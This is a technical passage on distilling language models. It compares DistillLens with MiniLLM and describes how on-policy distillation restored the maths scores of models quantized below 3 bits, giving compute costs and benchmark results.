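Learning more from the teacher can also replace some rollouts. *DistillLens* trains the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions, using only fixed text. A student with 120 million parameters averaged 21.1 on ROUGE-L, compared with 17.2 for ordinary distillation and 21.3 for MiniLLM, which is on-policy and trains more slowly. Combining DistillLens with MiniLLM gave 21.9, so training on the student's own text still helped.

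Developers can also save rollouts for a short final stage. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed language models to fewer than 3 bits per weight, which reduced their scores in mathematics and programming to almost zero. Distillation on fixed text restored short answers better than long ones, which often became endlessly repetitive. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this stage took 820 GPU-hours and used about 4.9 million sequences. On-policy distillation then took only 57 GPU-hours and at most 17,000 rollouts. Each rollout took at least 20 times as much GPU time as a fixed sequence, but far fewer were needed. The model's score on competition maths rose from 2.2% to 36.0%.

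In a separate test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues compared this final stage with the same number of further updates on fixed text written by the teacher. The maths score rose from 20.6% to 45.6% with on-policy training and to 23.2% with fixed text. Doubling or tripling the maths training on fixed text brought almost no further gain. The on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers, so training on the student's own prefixes may not explain the whole difference.
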